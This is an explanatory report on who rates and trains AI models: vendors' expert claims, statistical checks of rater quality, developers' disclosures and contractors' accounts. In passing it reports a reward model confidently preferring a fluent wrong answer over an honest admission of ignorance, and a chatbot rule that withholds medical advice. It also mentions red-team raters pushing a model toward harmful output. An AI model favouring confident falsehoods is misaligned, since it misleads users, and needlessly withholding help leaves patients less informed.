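Mercor's own benchmarks are closer to what the company sells. Its AI Productivity Index covers medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, and contractors help create the tasks and rubrics, according to Fortune. A related benchmark that lawyers built with the legal software company Harvey has 1,749 tasks, and the best model in Mercor's November 2026 ranking scored 27.4% on it. The score may be low because the lawyers wrote very hard tasks, but some of their criteria may also be wrong, and readers can't tell how many from the score alone.

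Claims about ethics are harder to assess because vendors and their critics use the word for different things, one of which is the treatment of workers. The research project Fairwork scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, recommends that buyers pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot and give workers a way to ask questions. The vendor Sama, which employs raters in Kenya, is certified as a B Corporation, a label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports a worker's complaint that Outlier suspended their account and never paid them the $20 to $30 they had earned.

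Mercor uses "ethical" in another sense when it connects its background checks to "ethical and professional conduct". It means that its contractors should be honest and have no record of fraud.

Neither sense has much to do with competence in moral questions. A vendor can pay its raters well and hire only honest people without any of them being good at judging such questions. Bad treatment can still distort raters' judgements, including moral ones, because people who fear losing their pay will write what the reviewer wants.

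In their main sales and recruitment material, Surge AI, Outlier and Mercor name doctors, lawyers, mathematicians, linguists, bankers and engineers, but not moral philosophers or clinical ethicists. None of the screening steps the companies describe tests moral reasoning. A developer could ask for philosophers, and Mercor's open call for academics would include them. But vendors advertise what they think customers will pay for, and that doesn't currently seem to include ethical expertise.

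### What a buyer can test

A developer can check a vendor's claims itself because it receives the labels. It can insert questions with known answers, measure inter-rater agreement, pay for a pilot, or have its own experts re-rate some of the items. These checks all work better for facts than for preferences.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers have trouble identifying careless raters. When two raters prefer different answers, both may be reporting their preferences accurately, so the developer can't mark either of them wrong. The developer also can't identify a careless rater from the trained model's performance, because training combines each rater's labels with those of many others and often with AI-generated data.

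They describe a rater by a single number $\eta$, the share of items she treats carefully. On the remaining items she picks at random. The developer wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items ($\eta = 0.8$). If an expert rates the same items again, the two of them agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone prefers the same answer and close to 0 when the two answers are about equally good.

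On close pairs, careful and careless raters agree with the expert almost equally often. If $p$ and $p_e$ are both 0.6, $\bar{c}$ is only 0.04, and a careful rater agrees with the expert 52.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the careless one.

Liu and colleagues propose showing a rater some of the same items twice and checking whether she gives the same answer. A careful rater may change her mind occasionally. If $\delta$ is the share of items on which she is so undecided that her second answer is a coin flip, the probability that her two answers match is

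$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

This doesn't depend on whether other people share her preferences. The table compares the checks for $\delta = 0.1$. The last column shows roughly how many items the developer needs to keep the risk of misjudging either kind of rater at or below 5%.

| Check | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Items needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
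| Gold question with a certain answer | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Same item twice | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Expert re-rates clear pairs (90% prefer one answer) | 82% | 76% | about 440 |
| Expert re-rates close pairs (60% prefer one answer) | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |

Real preference data contains both clear and close pairs. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal check based on everyone's true preferences would need 100 to 500 items per rater. The fourth consisted mostly of clear pairs and needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them each week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

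Repeating items is cheaper and can catch tired or dishonest raters, but like the consistency test described earlier, it doesn't measure knowledge. A careful student who knows no cardiology has $\eta = 1$, just like the cardiologist, so the result can't justify a specialist's price.

For that, the developer needs gold questions about the subject, which exist wherever the disagreement is about a fact. The developer's own cardiologist could write 30 pairs of answers in which the more pleasant one omits a serious risk. With the illustrative accuracies used earlier, 85% for a specialist and 65% for a lay rater, a pass mark of 23 out of 30 would admit about 93% of the specialists and 12% of the lay raters. The pairs must look like ordinary work, or raters will recognise them and make a special effort. A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025),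 also recommends this and adds that the answers should be highly certain. Such questions leave the close cases unchecked, where a specialist's judgement may be most valuable.

Inter-rater agreement is easier to collect because it requires no correct answers, but a vendor can make it look better than it is. Suppose two raters look for dangerous medical advice, and each of them passes 90% of the answers. They would agree on 82% of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, the usual correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

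$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

which is poor. When one of them flags an answer as dangerous, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 85% agreement.

A pilot lets the buyer try all these checks before it signs a large contract. Surge AI said in 2025 that it could launch a sample project for a business customer on the same day in most cases. A vendor might put its best people on the pilot and others on the contract. To guard against this, the buyer can ask for an identifier for each rater and keep inserting gold questions after the pilot.

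Checks also affect how raters behave if their pay depends on the results. Outlier advertises "quality-based rewards", and Liu and colleagues analyse how such rewards should work. They compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the score. In both cases the developer loses something because it sees only $n$ checked items instead of the rater's actual care. If each item carries information $I$, the loss shrinks in proportion to

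$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I n \log n}} \quad \text{for the bonus and} \quad \frac{1}{I n} \quad \text{for proportional pay}$$

Ignoring the logarithm, checking four times as many items halves the loss with a bonus but cuts it to a quarter with proportional pay. No other contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay. Earlier work favoured the bonus, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, whereas Liu and colleagues let them choose any level. The result is mathematical and assumes that raters respond only to money and effort. It also takes the score as given, so if the score measures agreement with a reviewer, proportional pay will be an efficient way to get raters to agree with that reviewer.

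### Checks by outsiders

People outside the contract have much less information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, had seven indicators on data labour, covering whether and where a developer used human labour, who employed the workers, their wages and protections, the instructions they received and the outside companies involved. Developers met only 17% of these on average. None of the seven covered the raters' qualifications, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether they were qualified. Published instructions would still have been useful, since they show how much a specialist could use her own judgement.

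The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary mainly covers where the data came from, such as public datasets, websites, users and other AI models. This helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The template doesn't require developers to state how many physicians rated answers or what those physicians were allowed to decide.

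Outsiders can learn more when specialists' work is public. In 2025, Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Academics around the world submitted questions to compete for a $500,000 prize pool, and Outlier recruited people to write problems at master's and PhD level. The organisers accepted a question for human review only if leading models had failed to answer it.

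In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using human experts and its own AI literature-search tool, it estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the official answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it may not be a gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for question writers and a light review process, which didn't require reviewers to fully check a writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

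The benchmark's organisers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviews covered somewhat different questions and an answer that conflicts with published research isn't always wrong. Even the lower figure is high for questions written by people with advanced training.

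The requirement that models fail probably made this worse. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models fail 20% of the sound ones. A model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so the share of wrong answers among the questions that get through is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.21$$

Authors who are right 95% of the time can produce a collection in which 21% of the answers are wrong, and that share grows as models improve. If models failed only 5% of the sound questions, about half of the accepted questions would have wrong answers.

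Vendors' ordinary work can have the same problem. Outlier, like Mercor, asks its experts to write questions that a model will get wrong, along with the correct answers. A developer that trains on these questions will teach its model some of the experts' mistakes. A second specialist can catch such mistakes by answering each question without seeing the first specialist's answer, but this roughly doubles the cost of the project's most expensive workers.

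## What developers disclose about their raters and experts

Developers know which vendors they hired, what they told the raters and how much of the raters' work they discarded. Some published much of this in 2022 and 2023, so the best-documented rater pools are the ones for models that hardly anyone uses now.

### The early rater pools

OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic described those for an early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and Google's laboratory DeepMind described those for its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

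| Model | Raters | Screening | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Agreement with the researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% | 73% between raters |
| Anthropic's assistant | US workers from MTurk and Upwork, about 20 of whom produced most of the data | Spot checks of their writing | 63% between raters and researchers |
| Sparrow | Native English speakers in the UK with a degree, from an unnamed crowdwork platform | A tutorial and comprehension checks with a pass mark of 75% | 67% between raters, choosing the best of three answers |

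After correcting for chance, agreement was about the same among Sparrow's raters as among InstructGPT's, and mediocre in both cases, although Sparrow's raw figure is lower. Sparrow's raters had three answers to choose from, so two of them would agree by chance only about a third of the time. Glaese and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, of 0.44. If InstructGPT's raters would have agreed by chance half the time, the same kind of correction turns their 72.6% agreement into $(0.726-0.5)/0.5 \approx 0.45$.

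OpenAI's screening favoured people whose judgements matched its researchers'. The researchers compared candidates' flags and rankings with their own, gave candidates' replies to sensitive prompts a score out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Only in this last question did the researchers look for knowledge they might lack themselves, and they relied on candidates' own word for it.

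Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about their background. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, ahead of Americans. Ten respondents had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's and two had finished high school. None had a doctorate. Half the pool didn't reply and may have included people with doctorates, but on this evidence the contractors were educated lay raters.

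The screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors more consistent. OpenAI's second group of contractors, who came from the same vendors but didn't take the test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The test may still have served its purpose of finding people who agreed with the researchers. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so it had no second label to check for mistakes.

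OpenAI also dropped a question that called for safety expertise. It first asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how somebody would use the answer. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violence or insulted a protected group. A careful lay rater can answer those, but an answer that helps somebody culture a dangerous microbe may contain neither violence nor insults, so questions like these could miss it.

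### Anthropic's crowdworkers and DeepMind's rules

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would make up for less checking. They checked the raters' writing rather than their labels because they guessed, without testing it, that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges. At that stage about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, a small group for an approach that relied on a variety of views.

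These raters produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for red-teaming. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, then picked the *more* harmful of two answers. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts. The raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

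On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model trained on such raters' judgments agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if many of the raters' errors were scattered. But it also made a few confident mistakes, which show the limits of what it could learn from them. In the worst one, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation of how US presidential elections work to an answer in which the assistant admitted it didn't know. The explanation put the total number of electors at 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win.

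This is the same kind of error as preferring the warm answer that omits the risk of bleeding, but it isn't clear evidence against lay raters. People wrote both answers, whereas the reward model had learned only from answers written by models. Bai and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains the error.

DeepMind took a third approach and wrote 23 rules for its chatbot, Sparrow. A rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether Sparrow had done so. Most of the rules came from research on harmful language and related risks. The researchers consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. Under the medical rule, Sparrow should not offer medical advice or give an impression of medical authority, and should suggest asking a doctor.

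Most people can tell whether Sparrow gave medical advice, but it takes a cardiologist to judge whether advice about a painkiller is correct. A rule against giving such advice therefore let DeepMind collect 1,168 ratings, 19% of them violations, without hiring a doctor. The rule also means that a patient on a blood thinner gets a less useful answer. A lawyer, not a doctor, helped with the wording, which suggests that the rule may protect the company better than it informs the patient.

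For factual questions, Sparrow showed raters search results beside its answer so they could check the claim without knowing the subject. This helped, but Glaese and colleagues concede that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported the answer.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgement, and Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow as gathering evidence. That seems right for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. But Sparrow looks a lot like extension by Coyne's own criteria, because DeepMind wrote the correct answers for the tutorial and comprehension checks itself and used only data from raters who passed.

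### Meta's raters

Meta published more about its method than about the people involved. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model, but didn't say how many raters it had or who they were. The people who wrote example answers had to pass tests of grammar, reading comprehension, writing and sensitive topics. It isn't clear whether the raters who compared answers took the same tests.

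Meta told people writing answers to problematic prompts to put harmlessness above helpfulness, according to *Llama 2* (2023). OpenAI had set the opposite priority for training data. Two equally skilled raters could therefore have written opposite answers to the same risky request because they worked for different customers.

Meta also used a detail that most projects discarded. Its raters marked each preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and the reward model's training loss took the mark into account:

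$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. If the two answers about the painkiller have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 with no margin. If the cardiologist marks B as significantly better and this adds a margin of 1, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the scores further apart. The reward model can then learn that a missing warning matters more than a clumsy phrase. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

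*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of data collection in which raters compared answers from two different models and could then improve the one they preferred. A cardiologist, for example, could choose one answer and rewrite it in a friendlier tone, and Meta would rank her version above both originals. Editing uses far more of a rater's expertise than choosing does, if the rater has any, but Meta doesn't mention qualifications in its description of the editing.

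### What the newer documents leave out

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documents on six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, including who chose the training objectives, how the company hired and prepared its raters, and how much data they produced. Most of the answers came from the early papers. Documents on newer models mainly report benchmark results and new capabilities.

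| Developer and models | What Chalkidis found about the raters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Nothing on recruitment, screening or training |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 4 | Workers from several unnamed platforms choose between answers, grade them and try to break the model |
| Google, Gemini | For some projects, Google considers raters' gender, age and ethnicity; it also follows guidelines on the treatment of data workers |
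| Meta, Llama 4 | Unnamed vendors supply human data, which Meta combines with synthetic data |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 and later | Raters rank answers, but nothing on who they are |

None of these passages names a vendor or gives a qualification. Chalkidis didn't ask specifically about inter-rater agreement, but the passages he quotes about newer models contain little about it. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 at least summarises its six labelling criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. This summary is more useful than a job title because it shows what the raters were looking for.

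The survey is one researcher's working paper, and it gets some release dates wrong, putting GPT-4 in November 2023, eight months late. Chalkidis may also have missed some disclosures, since he describes information buried in the appendices of 100-page documents. The survey stops at GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so it can't show whether developers have become more open in 2026. Still, Chalkidis looked for detailed accounts of raters and found almost nothing, so the five companies probably hadn't published any.

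A developer's silence about specialists isn't evidence that none took part, because developers have commercial reasons not to name their vendors, whom a rival could easily hire. Very different practices would also produce the same documents. A cardiologist or a student may have judged a chatbot's answers about blood thinners, or the developer may have asked both and followed the student. It's also possible that no person judged those answers, given that Meta says most of the training data for Llama 3 came from models.

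Researchers also lack the data for the most obvious test of whether specialists help, because developers don't publish how many hours of specialist work go into each model. With those figures, researchers could check whether models with more specialist work give better medical or legal answers. The comparison would be crude, with many confounding factors, because companies that can afford more doctors can also afford more computing power.

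### Experts whom developers engage directly

Developers say more about the experts who test their models. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI says it engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to look for dangerous behaviour. Some of their work affected training. For example, OpenAI collected extra data to make the model better at refusing to explain how to synthesise dangerous chemicals.

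This is a documented way for safety expertise to influence a model's behaviour, and it depended on OpenAI choosing the right experts. In a passage that Chalkidis quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that its approach probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, an average of about 22 hours each. OpenAI doesn't separate the experts from the other testers in that total.

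The most detailed public account of specialists' work is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *HealthBench*, describe 262 physicians from 26 specialties who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations, and the physicians wrote rubrics for them with 48,562 different criteria between them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is

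$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

Suppose the cardiologist writes a rubric for the painkiller question. She gives 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for telling the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and 3 for a warm tone. She takes off 8 if the answer says the painkiller is safe. Answer A is warm but leaves out the warning and the referral, so it gets 3 of 18 points, or 17%. Answer B includes both but is curt, so it gets 15, or 83%. The rubric gives OpenAI her reasons and how much each one matters, whereas a comparison would show only that she preferred B.

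A language model, GPT-4.1, grades whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians graded only some of the answers, and the researchers compared the model's grades with theirs. On a scale called macro F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5 at best, the model scored about 0.71. In five of the seven groups of conversations, it scored higher than the average physician did when compared with other physicians. This is decent evidence that the model can apply a physician's criteria about as well as another physician can. But the check used only 34 standard criteria on which several physicians had agreed, and it doesn't show that the thousands of criteria each written for a single conversation are medically right.

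Physicians also wrote answers themselves. When shown answers from OpenAI's 2024 models, they could improve on them, but they could not improve on answers from the April 2025 models, at least according to the rubrics. Doctors don't usually write long chat messages, so this isn't a fair test of their medical skill. It does suggest that physicians now help a developer more by writing grading criteria than by writing example answers.

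HealthBench shows that a developer can gather physicians' judgement on a large scale and publish the details. But OpenAI presented it as a test, and it doesn't establish that these 262 physicians trained any model. No comparable details are public about the raters who did train OpenAI's recent models.

### Who writes the ethical and safety rules

Chalkidis found the same three objectives in all six families of models: answers should be helpful, harmless and truthful. These objectives come from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, whom Chalkidis calls a highly influential "undeclared authority". In half the cases, there is no record of who chose the objectives, and he infers that the developer's own staff did. Amanda Askell is a philosopher by training, so the objectives drew on some ethical expertise, but it came from an Anthropic employee rather than a vendor.

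Developers turn these broad aims into more specific documents. OpenAI has usage policies, which set out what customers may do with its models, and first published its Model Spec in 2024. Google has safety policies for Gemini on topics such as hate speech and weapons, and tells the model to give several perspectives where there is no consensus. Google DeepMind's safety council draws on outside expertise and the company's own ethics research, but Google mentions this when describing how it reviews models, not how it chooses their objectives.

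Some of these documents now do work that raters used to do. The first well-known method was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, only eight months after the paper by Bai and colleagues. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers.
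2. A language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human preference data about harm.

People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the only human input was the 16 principles, which the researchers acknowledge choosing in a rather ad hoc way. Within a year, Anthropic had largely stopped asking crowdworkers to decide what was harmful.

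Coyne points out that when the model decides whether an answer is "harmful", it relies on how people use that word in the text it learned from. The designers choose the principles, but when a principle is vague, much of the judgement depends on that text. He also describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles. Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, and Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from that project.

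Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution, published in January 2026, which explains the reasoning behind its requirements. Askell is its main author, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher on the staff, wrote significant parts. If Claude's training draws on ethical expertise, that expertise more plausibly comes through the constitution than through a vendor's raters.

OpenAI's version is called Rule-Based Rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that human safety labels had caused problems because the instructions were too vague and raters fell back on their own views. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. A clinician with experience of crisis work abroad might have noticed this,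 but OpenAI responded by writing better rules.

The researchers split the policy into small statements that are true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimates how far each statement holds, and the result adds to the ordinary reward:

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the estimate for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. The comparison favours rules partly because OpenAI's own policy defined what counted as a safe answer. It shows that a model applies the policy more faithfully than OpenAI's raters did, but it can't show whether the policy is right.

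### Do vendors apply rules that others write?

The record mostly supports the claim that, for ethics and safety, vendors supply people to apply rules written by developers and their advisers. OpenAI's researchers wrote InstructGPT's instructions, DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules with a company lawyer, and Meta told its writers to put harmlessness first. Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards shift much of the work of applying rules from people to a model. No published document credits a vendor with an ethical or safety rule in any of these cases.

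The clearest exception is Anthropic's 2022 assistant, whose crowdworkers decided what was helpful and harmful. But Anthropic hadn't chosen them for their expertise in such judgements. Bai and colleagues thought researchers alone shouldn't settle these questions, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might one day take them on.

The claim is weaker for specialist knowledge. HealthBench's physicians wrote the criteria themselves, and vendors such as Mercor say their professionals do similar work for customers. Outsiders also cannot rule out that vendors help write the rules for newer models, because developers seldom publish the detailed instructions.

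Rules also give the people who apply them more discretion than the rule writers may intend. Chalkidis concludes that raters have substantial discretion, even if guidelines and training heavily influence how they use it. For example, Google's policies for its Gemma models cover medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A Google employee can write that rule without medical training, but whoever applies it to an answer about blood thinners has to know the consensus.

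## What workers, leaked documents and reporters describe

On some commercial projects, the people who judged specialist answers knew little about the subject. Developers and vendors seldom publish such details, so most have come from contractors, former employees and leaked documents.

### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to help train Google's AI models, and planned to staff it with authorities in the relevant fields. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a June 2025 report by the business magazine *Inc.* on internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale AI called "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The contributors were independent contractors who worked through Scale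 AI's Outlier and Remotasks platforms.

Two former workers blamed the recruitment. One said the work often called for advanced degrees that many contributors didn't have. The other, who had managed a queue at Remotasks, reviewing and approving contributors' work, said customers asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also remembered Scale AI assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. There weren't enough reviewers to catch them all, so many of them got paid for nonsense. Some that Scale AI removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

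Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This rule did not check expertise, so it would exclude qualified specialists in those countries but admit spammers who hid their location with a VPN. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

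Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before any data went to customers. It may be partly right, since a company that is fighting spam will produce documents about it. But its reply doesn't address the complaint about degrees, because removing spam doesn't ensure that the remaining contributors are experts. The documents are good evidence that spam was a serious problem in those months, but the claim that nobody checked degrees rests on former workers' memories. If they are right, contributors' stated credentials are not reliable evidence that experts trained the models.

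Scale AI may also have recruited real experts without using them. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored. The investigation found that Scale AI recruited thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" around the world and left them idle for months while people on minimal wages kept doing the work. Casilli thinks the tutors were recruited to impress investors. An ordinary mismatch between recruitment and demand could also explain why they were idle, but in either case their professional judgement did not reach a model.

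### An instruction not to skip

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, supplies Google with raters for its Gemini models. Its guidelines used to tell raters to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, Google had GlobalLogic change this rule, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch saw and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if a large part of it was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

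Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology. A rater with no scientific background could skip it under the old rule but had to rate the answer under the new one. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone who could do it better.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to rate only the parts they understood.

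The strength of this defence depends on what Google does with the notes. A rater who knows nothing about blood thinners can still judge whether an answer is clear and polite. If Google keeps her style rating separate and ignores her rating of the medicine, it gains useful data and loses nothing. If it merges everything into one score and drops the note, a long, warm answer that omits the risk of bleeding may score highest. When raters skip such items, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, a developer can see the gaps and fill them, but it can't easily tell an uninformed rating from an informed one.

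Google's reply also suggests that these ratings served to evaluate Gemini rather than train it, which would make the case less relevant to RLHF. In 2025, a GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that she was under pressure to work faster while handling topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism. She imagined a patient sitting in a car just after the diagnosis, googling "what I'm editing". Google again said that raters provide external feedback and don't directly affect its models. But editing an answer involves more than rating it, so either her work went beyond what Google described or Google had people edit medical answers only to test the model. GlobalLogic paid its American raters $16 to $21 an hour, far less than a medical specialist would usually earn.

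Both accounts concern the third link, whether the instructions and the time allowed let a rater's judgement affect the ratings. A doctor on the same project could still have applied her knowledge to medical answers, but she would also have had to rate legal answers, which she could previously have left to a lawyer.

### Shrinking time limits and help from chatbots

The journalist Josh Dzieza wrote the fullest account of working for Mercor for The Verge and New York Magazine. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quoted it in March, and 凤凰网 later published it in Chinese. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers across the data supply chain. Nearly all said that as a project went on, the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Mercor removed workers who couldn't keep up and recruited new ones.

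One of them, a retail expert, had to find requests that would make a model fail, and was trying to do it with a dashboard for managing stock. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She eventually switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it make the prompt sound more human.

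Her credential was genuine and, judging by her first attempts, she used her own knowledge until the limits tightened. Her final submission came partly from the kind of model it was supposed to test. Vendors strictly forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly fight machine-written work. Machine-written data isn't always bad. Meta deliberately used a lot of it for Llama 3, but it knew which data was machine-written. Mercor's customer would have unknowingly paid an expert's rate for a chatbot's idea, and might have taken it as evidence of what retail professionals find difficult.

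Mercor monitors its contractors with Insightful, a program that times their work to the second and tracks what they do on their computers. Mercor may deduct time that the program counts as unproductive. A worker who doesn't type for several minutes is prompted to say whether they have been working. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI. But it also discourages some habits that make specialists worth hiring. A cardiologist who stops typing to check a journal article may have to explain herself or lose the pay.

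Chris, a television writer, was afraid of losing his place on a project, so he turned Insightful off while reading instructions and kept working without pay when he ran over the time limit. The extra time probably improved his work, but leaving it unrecorded made the tasks look quicker than they were. If managers use such records to set the next limit, people who log all their hours will seem slow.

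By April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over a data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with customers. One suit also claims that it shared applicants' background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that three earlier suits challenged Mercor's reliance on independent contractors, who have little say in their work or insight into it.

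These suits are about privacy and employment and don't establish anything about the quality of the data. If the allegation about sharing is true, though, customers could have checked a vendor's work by seeing how long a physician spent on an answer and whether she opened a chatbot, which they can't learn from her labels.

### Professionals outside their field

Some professionals spend much of their time on tasks that have little to do with their profession. An aspiring screenwriter whom Dzieza interviewed had to record himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while making the pots and pans in his kitchen clatter. On another occasion, he recorded himself giving financial advice by phone to successive groups of people, who he guessed were other contractors. This was a reasonable use of his time if the customer wanted natural-sounding conversation, but he was the wrong person for the task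 if it wanted good financial advice, and he had no way of knowing which it wanted.

Contractors often don't know what their work is for. Managers refer only to "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers from telling even colleagues who a customer is. Ernest, a former online tutor, played recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. He guessed he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally. This secrecy protects customers from their rivals, but it prevents specialists from pointing out that a task is badly designed for its purpose.

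A mismatch between a worker's background and the task is more worrying when the task calls for clinical judgement. *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer's account, describes grading a chatbot's replies to people who asked whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. Some replies told users that they definitely had autism or that their father was clearly bipolar. The writer graded each reply from 1 to 5 and justified the grade. The project manager was a 22-year-old recent graduate who had wanted to go into investment banking.

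A good screenwriter may be better than most people at noticing that a reply is cold or patronising. But deciding whether a chatbot should diagnose somebody's father from a few lines of text takes clinical and safety expertise, which a career in television doesn't provide. The mistake here is easy to spot, so a sensible lay rater would probably have marked the reply down. A more cautious reply that missed signs of a crisis would have been harder to judge. The writer doesn't mention a psychologist among the managers, although one may have written the instructions.

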